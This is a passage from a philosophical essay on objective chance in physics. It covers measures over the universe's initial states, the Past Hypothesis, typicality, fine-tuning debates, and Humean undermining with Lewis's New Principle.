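2. By the Basic Principle, C(K | S) = 0. Since K is part of S, C(K) is also 0.
3. The conditional credence C(A | K) is then 0 / 0, which is undefined, so the principle can't set it equal to 1/2.

The same argument works for any region of finite volume. For a region of infinite volume, the chance of A is 0 if the part of the region where A is true has finite volume, and otherwise it is ∞ / ∞, which is undefined. Every chance strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore relative to a region to which the person initially gives zero credence. Ordinary evidence, such as "the gas in this box is at 27°C and nothing else exists", picks out regions of finite volume because a limit on energy also limits speed.

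Meacham suggests two repairs. The first states the principle directly for a person whose total evidence is K, without mentioning initial credences. Their credence in A should be the chance of A given K. The drawback is that initial credences no longer contain all the rules for learning. The second repair adopts the philosopher Alan Hájek's proposal that conditional credence is basic. C(A | K) can then be 1/2 even though C(K) is 0, and the ratio formula constrains it only when C(K) is above zero.

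These repairs specify what people should believe once they have K, but they don't help anyone test the law. If a theory gives probability zero to every finite region, it gives probability zero to everything we ordinarily observe, so by Bayes's theorem those observations will favour any rival that gives them a positive probability.

The Past Hypothesis removes both difficulties if it selects an initial macrostate P of finite volume. The probability of any A is then

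μ(A) = m(A and P) / m(P),

and the whole space of permitted states has probability 1. Barrett and Chen's Law-to-Credence Principle needs a measure of this kind, because it sets credence in A equal to μ(A) and no credence can be above 1.

The total weight can be finite without a sharp boundary around P. Wallace (2023), in *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*, considers a toy Newtonian universe in a box, where each particle's initial position is random and its momentum follows a bell curve. Every momentum is possible, but the total weight is 1 because very large momenta have very little weight.

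### Exact states

Selecting a finite region doesn't help with evidence that is too precise, such as the fact that the doubling universe started at exactly 0.3. The formula gives 0 / 0, but anyone who learned the starting value should be certain of heads at the second tick.

Lewis's answer was to use infinitesimals. Suppose the person's initial credence in each exact starting number is the infinitesimal ε. Then C(heads at the second tick | start at 0.3) = ε / ε = 1, as it should be. But these credences don't fit the dynamics as well as length does. The universe is at exactly 0 after one tick if it started at 0 or at 0.5, so the credence that it is at 0 then is 2ε, while the credence that it started at 0 is only ε. Length doesn't have this problem, because {0} and {0, 0.5} both have length zero, and for ordinary intervals the doubling rule leaves the probabilities the same at every tick.

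Hájek's primitive conditional credences give the right answer without any division. A start at 0.3 entails heads at the second tick, so the credence in heads given that start is 1. One of Hájek's examples is a point chosen at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. The equator has no area, but it seems obvious that if the point is on the equator, it has a 50% probability of being in the western hemisphere.

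Neither approach tells us which value to use when the answer isn't so obvious. Suppose a law picks two numbers x and y evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and someone learns that they are exactly equal. How confident should this person be that x is below 1/2? They might approximate the evidence in two ways:

| Approximate evidence | Shape in the square of possible pairs | Probability that x is below 1/2 |
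|---|---|---|
| The difference x − y is very close to 0 | A strip of even width along the diagonal | 1/2 |
| The ratio y / x is very close to 1 | A wedge that narrows towards the corner at 0 | 1/4 |

Both shapes shrink to the same diagonal line, but conditioning on them gives different probabilities however thin they become. Mathematicians call this the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. The law fixes the probabilities conditional on each strip and wedge, but not those conditional on the line itself. The same choice arises when physicists suppose that a gas has an exact total energy. They usually treat this as the limit of ever narrower ranges of energy, which is a sensible convention, but the measure doesn't require it.

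Evidence with probability zero rarely matters for ordinary people, because real measurements give a range of values, and the range has positive probability. It matters more for Lewis's version of the principle, because his chances depend on a complete history up to a time. Under a law with a continuous range of initial states, any such history usually has measure zero, so we can't get Lewis's chances from the law by dividing by the history's probability.

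### How many particles there are

A theory like classical statistical mechanics gives chances only after we fix some facts about the universe, such as the number of particles, their masses and the size of space. Each choice gives a different state space with its own measure, and the theory has no measure over the choices. If the number of particles differs, the volumes aren't even in the same units. The state space of one particle on a track has two dimensions and that of two particles has four, so comparing their volumes is like comparing a length with an area.

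Meacham concludes that a person has to divide their credence among the state spaces without help from chance. If T is the theory and n is the number of particles, then

C(A | T) = the sum, over every possible n, of C(n | T) × ch(A | T and n).

Only the last factor comes from the theory. Suppose n has two possible values, and the chance of A is 0.9 if n has the first value and 0.4 if it has the second. Two people who are certain of the theory can then differ in their confidence in A without either making a mistake. Someone who gives the first value a credence of 70% should be 0.63 + 0.12 = 75% confident of A, while someone who gives it 30% should be 0.27 + 0.28 = 55% confident.

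For most everyday predictions, the difference will be tiny. The chance that ice melts in warm water is almost exactly 1 whether the universe contains a given number of particles or ten times as many, so an average of these chances is also close to 1. The choice would matter for a question such as how much matter lies beyond the observable universe.

The Past Hypothesis fills this gap only if it specifies the missing numbers. In Wallace's toy universe, the density of the initial macrostate determines the number of particles, given the stipulated size of the box and mass of each particle. The macrostate's low entropy does not help determine that number.

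A law can also fail to give probabilities to very fine-grained facts. Quantum statistical mechanics alone gives probabilities to sets of possible wave functions. If there are further facts that the wave function doesn't settle, such as exact particle positions, it gives them no probability, and a person's credences about them are again up to that person. Bohmian mechanics supplies probabilities for particle positions through an additional measure.

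### Worlds that differ only by a rotation

State spaces can also contain too many possibilities. Let A₁ be a region of state space, and let A₂ be the region produced by rotating every state in A₁ by 90 degrees about some axis. The rotation preserves the particles' distances from one another and their relative motions. If A₁ and A₂ don't overlap and K is their union, the chance of A₁ given K is 1/2, because rotation doesn't change volume.

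Meacham asks which possible worlds A₁ contains. Each state in A₁ has a rotated twin in A₂, and if the universe contains nothing but these particles, no fact about their arrangement distinguishes the twins. Many philosophers think such twins represent the same world. On that view, A₁, A₂ and K all contain the same worlds, so they are the same proposition. But given K, K has a chance of 1 and A₁ has a chance of 1/2. We could instead say that A₁ contains a world only if it contains every state that represents that world. Then A₁ contains no worlds, and its chance should be 0.

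Meacham sees three ways out:

- We can deny that A₁ has a chance, and allow chances only for regions that contain all the states representing a world or none of them.
- We can hold that the twins really are different worlds, even though they are exactly alike. Philosophers call the facts that would distinguish them haecceities.
- We can say that chances apply to something other than sets of worlds. The rule connecting chance with credence would then need rewriting, because credences apply to sets of worlds.

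Denying that A₁ has a chance seems to be the least damaging option. Facts about how things are arranged relative to one another, such as "the ice is half melted", hold in a state whenever they hold in its rotated twin. The regions that correspond to these facts keep their chances, and the ratio μ(A and K) / μ(K) is unchanged.

The Past Hypothesis doesn't remove this problem. If it describes a beginning in terms of density and temperature, and picks out no special place or direction, its region contains the twin of every state in it. In infinite space, the repair for infinite measure also fails, because we can shift any state of finitely many particles by any distance in any direction and get another permitted state, so the region has infinite volume. To get a finite total, we have to put the particles in a box, as Wallace does, or count shifted twins only once.

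### Universes with an infinite measure

The problem of infinite measure also arises in modern cosmology. In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart described a natural measure on the universes allowed by general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The total measure is infinite even for simple universes that are the same everywhere and contain a single matter field. Cosmologists hoped to use this measure to find the probability of inflation, a period of extremely rapid expansion that most of them think occurred in the early universe. Hawking and Don Page found that, in a simple model, the universes with inflation and those without it both have infinite measure, so the ratio is undefined.

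A cut-off gives a definite probability, but one that depends on which cut-off we choose. For the particle on the track, the rightward and leftward states both have infinite area. If we ignore speeds above some limit, the probability that the particle is moving right is 1/2. If we set the limit twice as high for rightward motion, the probability is 2/3. Neither answer changes as we raise the limits towards infinity in the same ratio. In 2008 Gibbons and Neil Turok used one cut-off and found that the probability of inflation lasting long enough to explain what we see is roughly 1 in 10⁷⁸. Other cut-offs give a probability close to 1.

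A Past Hypothesis that selected a finite region would settle the matter, but it is unclear which region it should select. McCoy (2018), in *Did the Universe Have a Chance?*, points out that a big bang universe has a finite age but no first moment, just as there is no smallest positive number, so any time we choose for the initial region is somewhat arbitrary. John Earman has also objected that the entropy of the early universe isn't well defined. Wallace replies that the Past Hypothesis doesn't have to mention entropy, because it refers to whatever initial condition cosmologists eventually discover.

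Wallace's own proposal for that condition needs no measure over initial states. He argues that, on the most popular account of inflation, the universe entered it in one particular quantum state, the local quantum vacuum, which at that moment has the same structure as empty space. All the probabilities would then come from quantum mechanics. He acknowledges that some serious scientists reject inflation and that little is known about anything earlier, so the proposal may not apply to the actual beginning of the universe.

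## What a chance for a single initial state could be

If Wallace is right about the early universe, physics may need no probability over initial states, but the Mentaculus and Bohmian mechanics both depend on one. Physicists can test a claim about a tritium atom's chance of decaying by watching many atoms, but the universe began only once, and nothing came before its initial state to produce it. So it isn't obvious what it means for this state to have a probability, or why anyone's beliefs should follow that probability. Philosophers have tried to explain this probability as a real chance event, as a summary of history, as a measure of ignorance, and as a description of what nearly all initial states have in common.

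### A chance event at the beginning

The most literal view is that the initial state was a matter of chance. In *The Universe Had One Chance*, Demarest (2016) argues that a deterministic universe contains exactly one chance event, which settles its initial state, and that all other probabilities, including those of coin tosses, derive from this event as the Mentaculus describes. Unlike Loewer, she takes the chance to be a basic feature of the world, not part of a summary of what happens in it. She argues that this justifies our reliance on probabilities between 0 and 1, even though the initial state determined everything that followed.

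The view is also consistent with Lewis's claim that chance and determinism are incompatible. McCoy accepts that claim, but points out that on this view chance operates only at the start and deterministic laws operate only afterwards. Strictly speaking, such a theory isn't deterministic, because a deterministic theory needs laws that are deterministic at all times, not almost all.

Demarest holds that we have good evidence that the event happened and of what it was like. McCoy (2018), in *The Universe Never Had a Chance*, replies that we have neither. Suppose someone in the doubling universe records 100 ticks and counts 52 heads. They consider three hypotheses:

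- A chance event selected the starting number, with probability spread evenly by length.
- There was no chance event, but the same even spread is the best summary of what happens.
- A chance event selected the starting number from an uneven spread that gives heads a 70% probability at every tick.

The record is about 1,100 times as probable on an even spread as on the uneven one, so it counts heavily against the third hypothesis. But the first two hypotheses give the record the same probability, so their relative credibility doesn't change, however many ticks the person observes. We can therefore learn from frequencies what the chance event was like if there was one, as Demarest claims, but not that there was one.

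McCoy's later paper supports this with a result by the philosopher Charlotte Werndl. For any system that evolves by chance, there is a deterministic system that produces the same observations, and vice versa. For example, someone who sees only the heads and tails can't tell whether the doubling universe or a fair coin is producing them. McCoy also mentions the V2 rockets that hit London late in the Second World War. The strikes look random, but the weather and the condition of each rocket's parts may have determined every one.

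Demarest could reply that a chance event explains the frequencies better than a summary does. McCoy accepts that a theory's explanatory power sometimes justifies believing it, but thinks that anyone who argues this way must first rule out the alternatives or show that they are implausible.

It is also unclear when the chance event happened. Under deterministic laws, the state at any one time fixes the whole history, so a chance event at any time could have settled it. Imagine a universe that contains only a star and a planet that circles it once a year at constant speed. If chance settles the planet's position on 1 January, with probability spread evenly around the orbit, each history has the same probability as if chance had settled the position that way on 1 July. A defender can answer that causes come before their effects, so only a chance event at the start could have produced everything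 else. But the big bang universe has no first moment at which this event could have happened.

McCoy considers a chance event outside time that selects one complete history from all the possible ones. Cosmologists sometimes picture a Creator throwing a dart at the set of possible universes. In Albert's version, for Bohmian mechanics, God places the particles by some truly probabilistic procedure. Barrett and colleagues object that this explains the probability only by reference to the procedure, and nobody knows what kind of procedure it could be.

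Even if there was such an event, Humeans would object that it is a mystery why its chance should guide belief, as they do about all basic chances. A defender can reply that the Principal Principle is a basic rule that needs no further justification. Many philosophers accept this reply for the chance that a tritium atom decays, but it offers little help to anyone who doubts that the universe's initial state had a chance.

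### A summary of what happened

In Loewer's theory, the probability over initial states is part of the best system, which summarizes the whole history of the universe. That history, including how often ice melts and how often coins land heads, makes the probability correct, so a Humean doesn't need anything to have selected the initial state. It doesn't matter that the initial state occurred only once, because the summary covers a vast number of later events.

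In *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, Loewer explains why facts of this kind are suited to guide belief. Suppose you know that six of ten tosses landed heads, but nothing that distinguishes one toss from another. It seems you should be equally confident of heads on each toss. If your credence in each were 70%, you would pay $7 for ten tickets, one per toss, that each pay $1 if the toss landed heads, and you would get back exactly $6. Any credence other than 60% exposes you to a sure loss from bets on all ten. Loewer acknowledges that the step to equal confidence relies on the principle of indifference.

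The argument doesn't apply directly to initial states. The actual initial state has a frequency of 1 and all the others have a frequency of 0, so a summary could fit the facts perfectly by giving the actual state a probability of 1. Humeans rule this out because such a summary would be too complicated. In *Strong Determinism*, Chen (2024) considers a law that specifies the exact state of a classical universe with N particles. The law would have to list 6N numbers, which makes it too complex to belong to the best system.

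The doubling universe has the same feature. If we write its starting number in binary, the digits after the point are 1 for every head and 0 for every tail, in order. Stating the number exactly therefore means listing every result. When the results look like coin tosses, "probability is spread evenly by length" is a far shorter description and still very informative. But if the results alternate forever between tails and heads, the best summary is that the universe started at exactly 1/3, which involves no probabilities. So for a Humean, whether the initial state has a probability between 0 and 1 depends on how complicated the rest of history is.

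The main objection, which non-Humeans make to all Humean laws, is that a summary can't explain what it summarises. Humeans usually reply that the events make the law true, while the law explains each event by showing how it fits into a wider pattern. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what one expects from an explanation. Another objection is that Humean chances seem to give some probability to histories in which they would not be the chances.

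### Ignorance spread evenly

The probability might instead describe what a person who knows nothing about the initial state ought to believe. On this view it doesn't matter that the universe began only once. Someone can be 50% confident that a particular uncalculated digit of pi is even, although there is only one such digit and chance didn't determine it.

Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, says that many physicists treat probability as an extension of logic that measures how plausible one proposition makes another. They require identical states of knowledge to give identical probabilities. When a theory gives no reason to prefer any value of a quantity within a limited range, they often spread probability evenly over that range.

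But the result depends on which quantity we spread probability evenly over, such as a particle's speed or its energy. In the doubling universe, we could choose the starting number or its square. The table shows the probability of heads for each choice.

| Tick | Even over the starting number | Even over its square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 50% | 50.05% |

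The difference halves at every tick. Using the square gradually favours larger starting numbers, but later results depend on digits so far along that this preference hardly affects them. The roulette wheel works the same way. This helps the ignorance view, because people who choose different but reasonably smooth quantities will agree about most of what happens later. They will still disagree about the first few ticks, and someone who chose a strange enough quantity could get any answer at any tick.

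Barnes accepts that two people can't both express the same ignorance with different probabilities. He thinks the choice of quantity has to depend partly on the theory itself, through its symmetries or because it makes one description simpler than another. He cites the philosopher Robin Collins's point that, without some such limit, we could make even the most precise successful prediction in physics look trivial by rewriting the theory in other variables.

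Classical mechanics singles out a natural choice, the Liouville measure, because the laws of motion carry every region of phase space to another region of the same volume. But it doesn't follow from this fact about how states move that anyone should be equally confident that the initial state lies in one region as in another of equal volume. Barnes similarly says that a measure with the right symmetry doesn't by itself imply either chances or credences.

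The ignorance view also faces Loewer's objection that what people believe can't explain why ice melts. McCoy similarly says that the measure must be objective if it is to play its explanatory role in statistical mechanics. A defender could say that the microstate and the laws of motion explain the melting, and that the probability explains only why we should have expected it. This is a fair account of a single ice cube. But the laws of motion also allow ice to grow in warm water, and the defender can explain why it has melted everywhere and at every time only by saying that the universe happened to begin in a state with this result.

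### What nearly all initial states have in common

Some philosophers and physicists think physics needs much less than a full set of probabilities. They use the measure over initial states only to identify which features are typical, meaning that nearly all the states have them. In the doubling universe, for example, nearly all starting numbers produce between 49% and 51% heads in the first million ticks. The exceptions make up less than 1 part in 10⁸⁸ of the total length.

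Typicality has the advantage of depending much less on the choice of variable. If we spread probability evenly over the square of the starting number, the probability of a set is at most twice its length, so the exceptions are still negligible. The two measures give different probabilities for heads at the first tick, 50% and 75%, but the same typical frequency of heads over a million ticks. Since physicists test the theory mainly by frequencies, defenders of typicality say that this agreement is all they need.

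Wilhelm's *The Typical Principle* proposes a rule that connects typicality with belief. Consider all the worlds that the laws of physics allow and in which a person's total evidence is true. If a proposition is true in nearly all of these worlds, and the person's evidence supports that it is, then the person should believe the proposition. Under this rule, someone who knows that gases spread out to fill their containers in nearly all such worlds should believe that the gas in front of them will do so.

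Each part of the rule prevents a mistake:

- **Total evidence.** Suppose a colleague has carefully prepared a gas so that it will not spread out, and tells you so. Most gases spread out, but this one does not spread out in any world compatible with your evidence, so the rule doesn't tell you to expect it to.
- **Support from the evidence.** Someone from a hot, dry country who touches snow for the first time may not know that snow typically melts on fingers. The rule doesn't require them to expect it.
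- **The laws' own worlds and measures.** Wilhelm describes a measure that gives size 1 to every set containing one particular world, in which electrons are positively charged, and size 0 to every other set. By that measure electrons are typically positive, but nobody should believe that they are.

The last restriction means that the rule needs the laws to supply a measure, so we still have to explain what makes a measure the right one when we appeal to typicality. The answer matters less, though, because the same things are typical under many measures.

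Wilhelm's rule also has a problem with combining beliefs. Ten ticks of the doubling universe can produce 1,024 sequences, and for each sequence, about 99.9% of starting numbers do not produce it. If that counts as nearly all, then under Wilhelm's rule we should believe of each sequence that it will not occur, yet one of them must occur. Wilhelm discusses the same problem with a lottery, and blames the assumption that anyone who should believe two propositions should also believe their conjunction. This assumption causes trouble elsewhere too, since an author can reasonably believe every sentence in a book and also believe that the book probably contains a mistake.

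Wilhelm argues that the typicality rule may be more fundamental than the Principal Principle. He proves that it gives the same credences as the Principal Principle when nearly all the worlds compatible with a person's evidence agree about the chance. The proof also assumes, first, that a person's initial credence, given their evidence and the chance, should match their credence once they have that evidence, and second, that if someone with only admissible evidence should believe that an event's chance is 30%, their credence in the event should be 30%. Wilhelm denies that the second assumption makes the proof circular, because it connects two states of mind, whereas the Principal Principle connects a state of mind with a fact about the world. Even so, the proof relies on this assumption to turn a chance into a degree of belief. Typicality alone doesn't determine how confident to be in a single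 toss, and Wilhelm recommends keeping both rules.

Barrett and colleagues raise a different objection. In Bohmian mechanics, physicists say that the initial arrangement of particles is typical, but this could be a definition, a rule about belief or a law of nature, and each would imply something different about the actual arrangement. Wilhelm treats it as a rule about belief, so the problem of explaining ice returns. Barrett and colleagues prefer a law that rules out initial states that fail certain computable tests of randomness.

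### An urn and a fine-tuned universe

The meaning of a chance for the initial state affects a dispute about whether the universe is suspiciously well suited to life. Many physicists think that small changes to the constants of nature, or to the initial conditions, would have made life impossible. Barnes gives the example of the energy density of empty space. If we spread probability evenly over all values up to the limit at which current theories break down, the probability of a value that permits life is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Some people take such numbers as evidence for a creator, or for a vast collection of universes with different constants.

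Halvorson (2018), in *A Theological Critique of the Fine-Tuning Argument*, argues that fine-tuning is not evidence for a creator. A creator would also have chosen the laws of nature, so if those laws make most possible universes lifeless, the creator favoured lifeless universes. According to Barnes, Halvorson compares the universe to an urn containing one yellow ball and 99 otherwise identical purple ones. By the Principal Principle, one's credence that the ball drawn will be yellow should be 0.01, however the balls got into the urn. Halvorson holds that the laws of nature likewise set the probability of the universe's initial conditions, and that no deeper explanation can change it.

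Barnes replies that the contents of an urn don't determine any chances, because they don't tell us how someone will draw the ball. He gives a credence of 1/2 to the draw being indifferent to colour, 1/4 to its favouring yellow and 1/4 to its favouring purple. If the urn is so dark and narrow that preferences have no effect, the probability of yellow is still 0.01. If the urn is transparent and the balls are easy to pick out, it is

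1/2 × 0.01 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.255.

Barnes concludes that a measure over initial conditions doesn't imply that those conditions have chances, even if the measure follows naturally from the theory.

We can test both claims by asking what someone should conclude after seeing a yellow ball drawn. Suppose the urn is transparent, and the person starts 90% confident that the drawer is indifferent to colour and 10% confident that the drawer wants yellow.

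| What the person knows beforehand | Probability of yellow if the drawer is indifferent | Probability of yellow if the drawer wants yellow | Credence, after seeing yellow, that the drawer wanted yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what is in the urn | 0.01 | 1 | 92% |
| A law that the chance of yellow is 0.01, whoever draws | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% |

Halvorson is right about someone who knows such a law, and Barnes is right that knowing the contents of the urn is not the same as knowing the law. Newton's laws of motion are like the contents of the urn, since they specify which initial states are possible but not how probable each one is. The Mentaculus belongs in the second row because its Statistical Postulate explicitly adds the probabilities.

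The second row also assumes that the person is certain of the law. If they are 90% confident of the law and 10% confident of a rival on which yellow is certain, then seeing yellow raises their credence in the rival to 92%. A chance law keeps deeper stories from changing a person's credence only while the person is certain of the law. Barnes notes that supporters of the Past Hypothesis single out a special set of initial conditions, which Halvorson forbids. But they do this by proposing a new law, and Halvorson seems not to object to that. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Halvorson takes fine-tuning as evidence that we need a new cosmological theory.

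Barnes's view also has a drawback, because his answer of 0.255 depends on his starting credences. Someone who is 98% confident that the draw is indifferent, and divides the rest equally, should have a credence of only about 0.02 in yellow. If theories don't assign chances to initial states, two people who accept the same theory can disagree this much without either being mistaken.

### Laws that allow only one initial state

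All these disputes assume that the laws permit many initial states. Chen calls a theory strongly deterministic if its fundamental laws allow exactly one possible history. In classical physics, the only obvious way to achieve this is for the laws to list the 6N numbers that specify the initial state, but Chen argues that in quantum mechanics a simple law can achieve it.

Chen's example is the Everettian Wentaculus. In Hugh Everett's version of quantum mechanics, the quantum state never collapses, and every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Quantum statistical mechanics usually spreads probability evenly over all the wave functions compatible with a low-entropy beginning. Chen instead treats the even mixture of these wave functions as the actual state of the universe. A density matrix can represent this mixture as a single mathematical object,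 and the law that governs wave functions has a version for density matrices. Specifying the low-entropy beginning also specifies the mixture, so the law that sets this initial state is about as simple as the Past Hypothesis. This doesn't work as easily in classical physics, where a mixture of many arrangements of particles is not itself an arrangement of particles.

On this theory we don't need to explain the chance of the initial state, because the initial state could not have been different. Everything about the quantum state follows from the laws, and the only remaining question is why the laws are what they are. Chen thinks we may be unable to find out by observation whether our world is strongly deterministic. McCoy reaches a similar conclusion about chance events.

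If the theory's law allows only one history of the quantum state, every proposition about that history has a probability of 0 or 1. The Law-to-Credence Principle then has the strange consequence that someone who is certain of the law must be certain of the entire history, including parts that nobody could ever calculate. Wilhelm's rule is less demanding because it applies only when a person's evidence supports the claim about what is typical. Even a person who could do all the calculations would be uncertain about which branch they were in, and Everettians look for the probabilities of quantum mechanics in that uncertainty.

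Wallace instead arrives at a single initial state from cosmological evidence. In his toy universe, classical particles begin spread out almost evenly. If the particles repel one another, any clumps will disperse. If they attract one another, as matter does through gravity, clumps above a certain size pull in more particles and grow exponentially. Astronomers call this the Jeans instability, and it is central to the study of galaxies. Where the large clumps form depends on tiny irregularities in the initial state, so we need something like the Statistical Postulate to assign probabilities to the different patterns.

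If inflation began in the local quantum vacuum, as Wallace proposes, the real universe needs no such postulate, because quantum mechanics gives a probability to each pattern that could develop from that state. Unlike Chen's mixture, the vacuum is a pure state, described by a single wave function.

A law that specifies a single quantum state also avoids a problem about vagueness, because it doesn't require dividing the possible states into macrostates. Wallace has to make that division to state the Past Hypothesis for the toy universe, and the physics doesn't determine exactly where one macrostate ends and the next begins. If the boundary is vague, so are the exact probabilities that depend on it.

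How much Wallace's argument settles depends on where quantum probabilities come from. In the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber theory, they are chances of collapses, which happen repeatedly during the universe's history, so a single initial quantum state leaves only the familiar kind of chance. In Everett's version, a person is uncertain about which branch they are in. In Bohmian mechanics, the quantum state doesn't fix where the particles are, and the theory still needs a probability over their starting positions. The universe had only one initial arrangement of particles, so a Bohmian who accepts the argument still has to say what that probability means.

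## Laws that give probability to their own falsity

On the best-system account, the probability over the universe's initial state is part of the best summary of everything that happens. This gives the probability a clear meaning even though the universe began only once, but it also creates a logical problem, because the law gives some probability to its own falsity. The law allows many histories besides the actual one, and in some of them the best summary would contain a different law. Lewis found this problem in his own account of chance and called it the "big bad bug".

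### Two tosses of a coin

On the simplest Humean theory, the chance of heads is the actual proportion of tosses that land heads. In a world with exactly two tosses, one heads and one tails, the chance of heads on each toss is 1/2, and if the tosses are independent, the chance of two heads is 1/4. But if both tosses had landed heads, the proportion of heads would have been 1, and so would the chance of heads.

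Let L be the proposition that the chance of heads is 1/2. Suppose someone accepts the frequency theory and knows that there are only two tosses. The Principal Principle sets their credence in two heads, given L, at 1/4. But L is true only if exactly one toss lands heads, so their credence in two heads, given L, must be 0. Philosophers call two heads an undermining outcome, because L gives it a positive chance but would be false if it happened.

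Lewis's best-system account doesn't require chances to equal frequencies, but it has the same problem. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, imagines a world that consists of 1,000 coin tosses, about half of them heads, for which the best system gives heads a 50% chance on every toss. Suppose the first 500 tosses were evenly split. The chance that the other 500 all land heads is then 1/2⁵⁰⁰. If that happened, 750 of the 1,000 tosses would be heads, and the best system would be different. So the Principal Principle requires someone who knows the first 500 results and the best system to have a credence of 1/2⁵⁰⁰ in this future, while logic requires a credence of 0. The difference is too small to affect any practical decision, but the two requirements still contradict each other. Loewer adds that the contradiction arises only if the person also knows that the 1,000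 tosses are the whole history. If more tosses might follow, a run of 500 heads is compatible with a 50% chance.

One response is to classify chance laws as inadmissible evidence. On a Humean view, a chance law contains information about the future, because it rules out every undermining future. Ismael (2008), in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, compares such a law to a crystal ball. But if chance laws were inadmissible, the principle would never apply to someone who knew the law, and Lewis thought this would make it useless.

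### The same problem for a law over the universe

The contradiction is easier to see for a universe-wide law. The Law-to-Credence Principle sets Cr(A | L) equal to μ(A) for every event A. For a Humean, L is itself an event, because it is true in exactly those histories that L summarises best. If we let A be L, we get

Cr(L | L) = μ(L).

The left side is 1, because everyone should be certain of L supposing that L is true. In the world with two tosses, μ gives probability 1/4 to each of the four possible sequences, and L is true in two of them, so the right side is 1/2.

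Deterministic laws that assign probabilities to initial states can also give probability to their own falsity. Suppose the doubling universe lasts for only 1,000 ticks. Every starting number in an interval of length 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ just below 1 leads to 1,000 heads, and the best summary of such a history is "it always lands heads". The law that spreads probability evenly by length therefore assigns its own truth a probability below 1. The Statistical Postulate also gives some probability to initial microstates from which ice cubes regularly grow in warm water. If the Mentaculus is true because it is the best summary of what happens, it would be false in at least some of the resulting histories.

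### The New Principle

Hall, Thau and Lewis published a repair in 1994, which philosophers call the New Principle. For a universe-wide law, it is

Cr(A | L) = μ(A | L).

The New Principle says that credence in an event, given the law, should equal the probability that the law gives to the event conditional on the law's being true. If the event is the law's being true, both are 1. In the world with two tosses, both are 0 for two heads and 1/2 for heads followed by tails. The principle follows from Hall's idea that people should use chances conditional on all their evidence, if the law itself counts as part of that evidence.

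When a person also has evidence K, the rule becomes

Cr(A | L and K) = μ(A | L and K).

The credence can now differ from the chance even for an ordinary coin toss. Suppose a world contains exactly four tosses, the frequency theory is true, and someone knows the chance of heads is 1/2. They can infer that exactly two tosses land heads. Six sequences meet this condition, and μ gives each the same probability.

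| Results so far | Sequences left | Credence that the next toss lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH, TTHH | 1/2 |
| H | HHTT, HTHT, HTTH | 1/3 |
| HT | HTHT, HTTH | 1/2 |
| HTH | HTHT | 0 |

Someone drawing cards from a shuffled pack of two red and two black should have the same credences. Under the New Principle, gamblers who think that tails is "due" after a head would be right about this coin, though they are wrong about ordinary ones. The principle also changes how strongly data support a law. The probability of heads on the first two tosses is 1/4 according to μ, but the likelihood in Bayes's theorem is now 1/6.

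### Why the gap shrinks

The disagreement between the old and new rules gets smaller as histories get longer. Suppose there are n tosses and exactly half of them land heads. If the first toss lands heads, n/2 − 1 of the remaining n − 1 tosses are heads, so credence that the second lands heads is 1/(2(n − 1)) below 1/2.

| Number of tosses | Probability μ gives to exactly half heads | Credence in a second head after a first |
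|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.444 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.4995 |

The law gives itself less probability as the number of tosses rises, because an exact tie becomes less likely. The gap still shrinks, because knowing the total reveals less about any particular toss.

The best-system account is less strict, because a simple law can be the best one even if the frequencies don't match it exactly. Suppose "every toss has a 50% chance of heads" is the best system whenever between 48% and 52% of tosses land heads. This law gives itself a probability of about 38% in a world with 100 tosses, 81% in a world with 1,000, and 99.994% in a world with 10,000. The unconditional probability μ(A) can't differ from μ(A | L) by more than 1 − μ(L), because it is a weighted average of μ(A | L) and μ(A | not-L), with weights μ(L) and 1 − μ(L). In the world with 10,000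 tosses, this limit is about 1 in 16,000.

Evidence can widen the gap again. If someone in the world with 1,000 tosses has seen 999 of them, including 520 heads, and knows that the law is true, they should be certain that the last toss will land tails. Such cases arise when someone knows nearly the whole history and knows that it is about to end. No one in the real universe is close to that position, so physicists can go on using the unconditional probabilities.

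Lewis accepted the New Principle but wasn't happy with it. He still thought the original principle was the key to the concept of chance. Since nothing in a Humean world obeys the original principle exactly, he concluded that nothing there perfectly deserves the name "chance", but that something can come close enough.

### Doubts about the New Principle

*The New Principle* (2006), a seminar handout, raises several doubts about whether the rule makes sense for Humean chances. One is that the rule requires all reasonable people to agree. In the world with four tosses, a Humean who learns that the chance of heads is 1/2 learns only that there are two heads. Yet the New Principle requires everyone to be equally confident in each of the six remaining sequences. Someone who started out thinking that alternating sequences are more likely than streaks would break the rule, and it isn't obvious why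 the number of heads alone should forbid that opinion.

Another doubt is that reasonable credences would have to change abruptly. Suppose that in a world with 1,000 tosses, the best system gives heads a 50% chance if there are up to 520 heads and a 55% chance if there are slightly more. Changing one tail to a head leaves a sequence's probability unchanged under the 50% law and multiplies it by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, under the 55% law. So a reasonable person's credences must follow the first pattern up to 520 heads and switch to the second at 521, and every reasonable person must switch at the same place. Nobody has exact standards for weighing simplicity against fit, so the boundary is vague, and it would therefore be vague which initial credences are reasonable.

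The handout suggests that these demands for agreement would be less worrying if only one initial credence function were reasonable. Many Bayesians reject that view, and the view doesn't explain the sudden changes. Anyone who thinks reasonable people can start with different credences therefore has reason to be suspicious of the New Principle, unless they can explain why a summary of events should have this special authority.

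### Is there really a contradiction?

Vranas (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that Lewis's contradiction doesn't follow from his premises. Lewis claimed that the pattern of events determines the chances only in "worlds like ours", which excludes worlds with fundamental properties foreign to our own. An excluded world could have the same pattern of events as a world like ours but different chances. An undermining future and the law it undermines could therefore both hold in an excluded world, though not in a world like ours, so giving the combination positive credence need not be a logical mistake.

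Most of the philosophers who had published the contradiction, including Lewis, granted this but thought they could easily fix the argument. Let U be the proposition that, in worlds like ours, this particular future is incompatible with this law. U is about what is possible, so if true, it is necessarily true. If everyone should be certain of necessary truths, they should be certain of U, and so should give no credence to the future and the law together.

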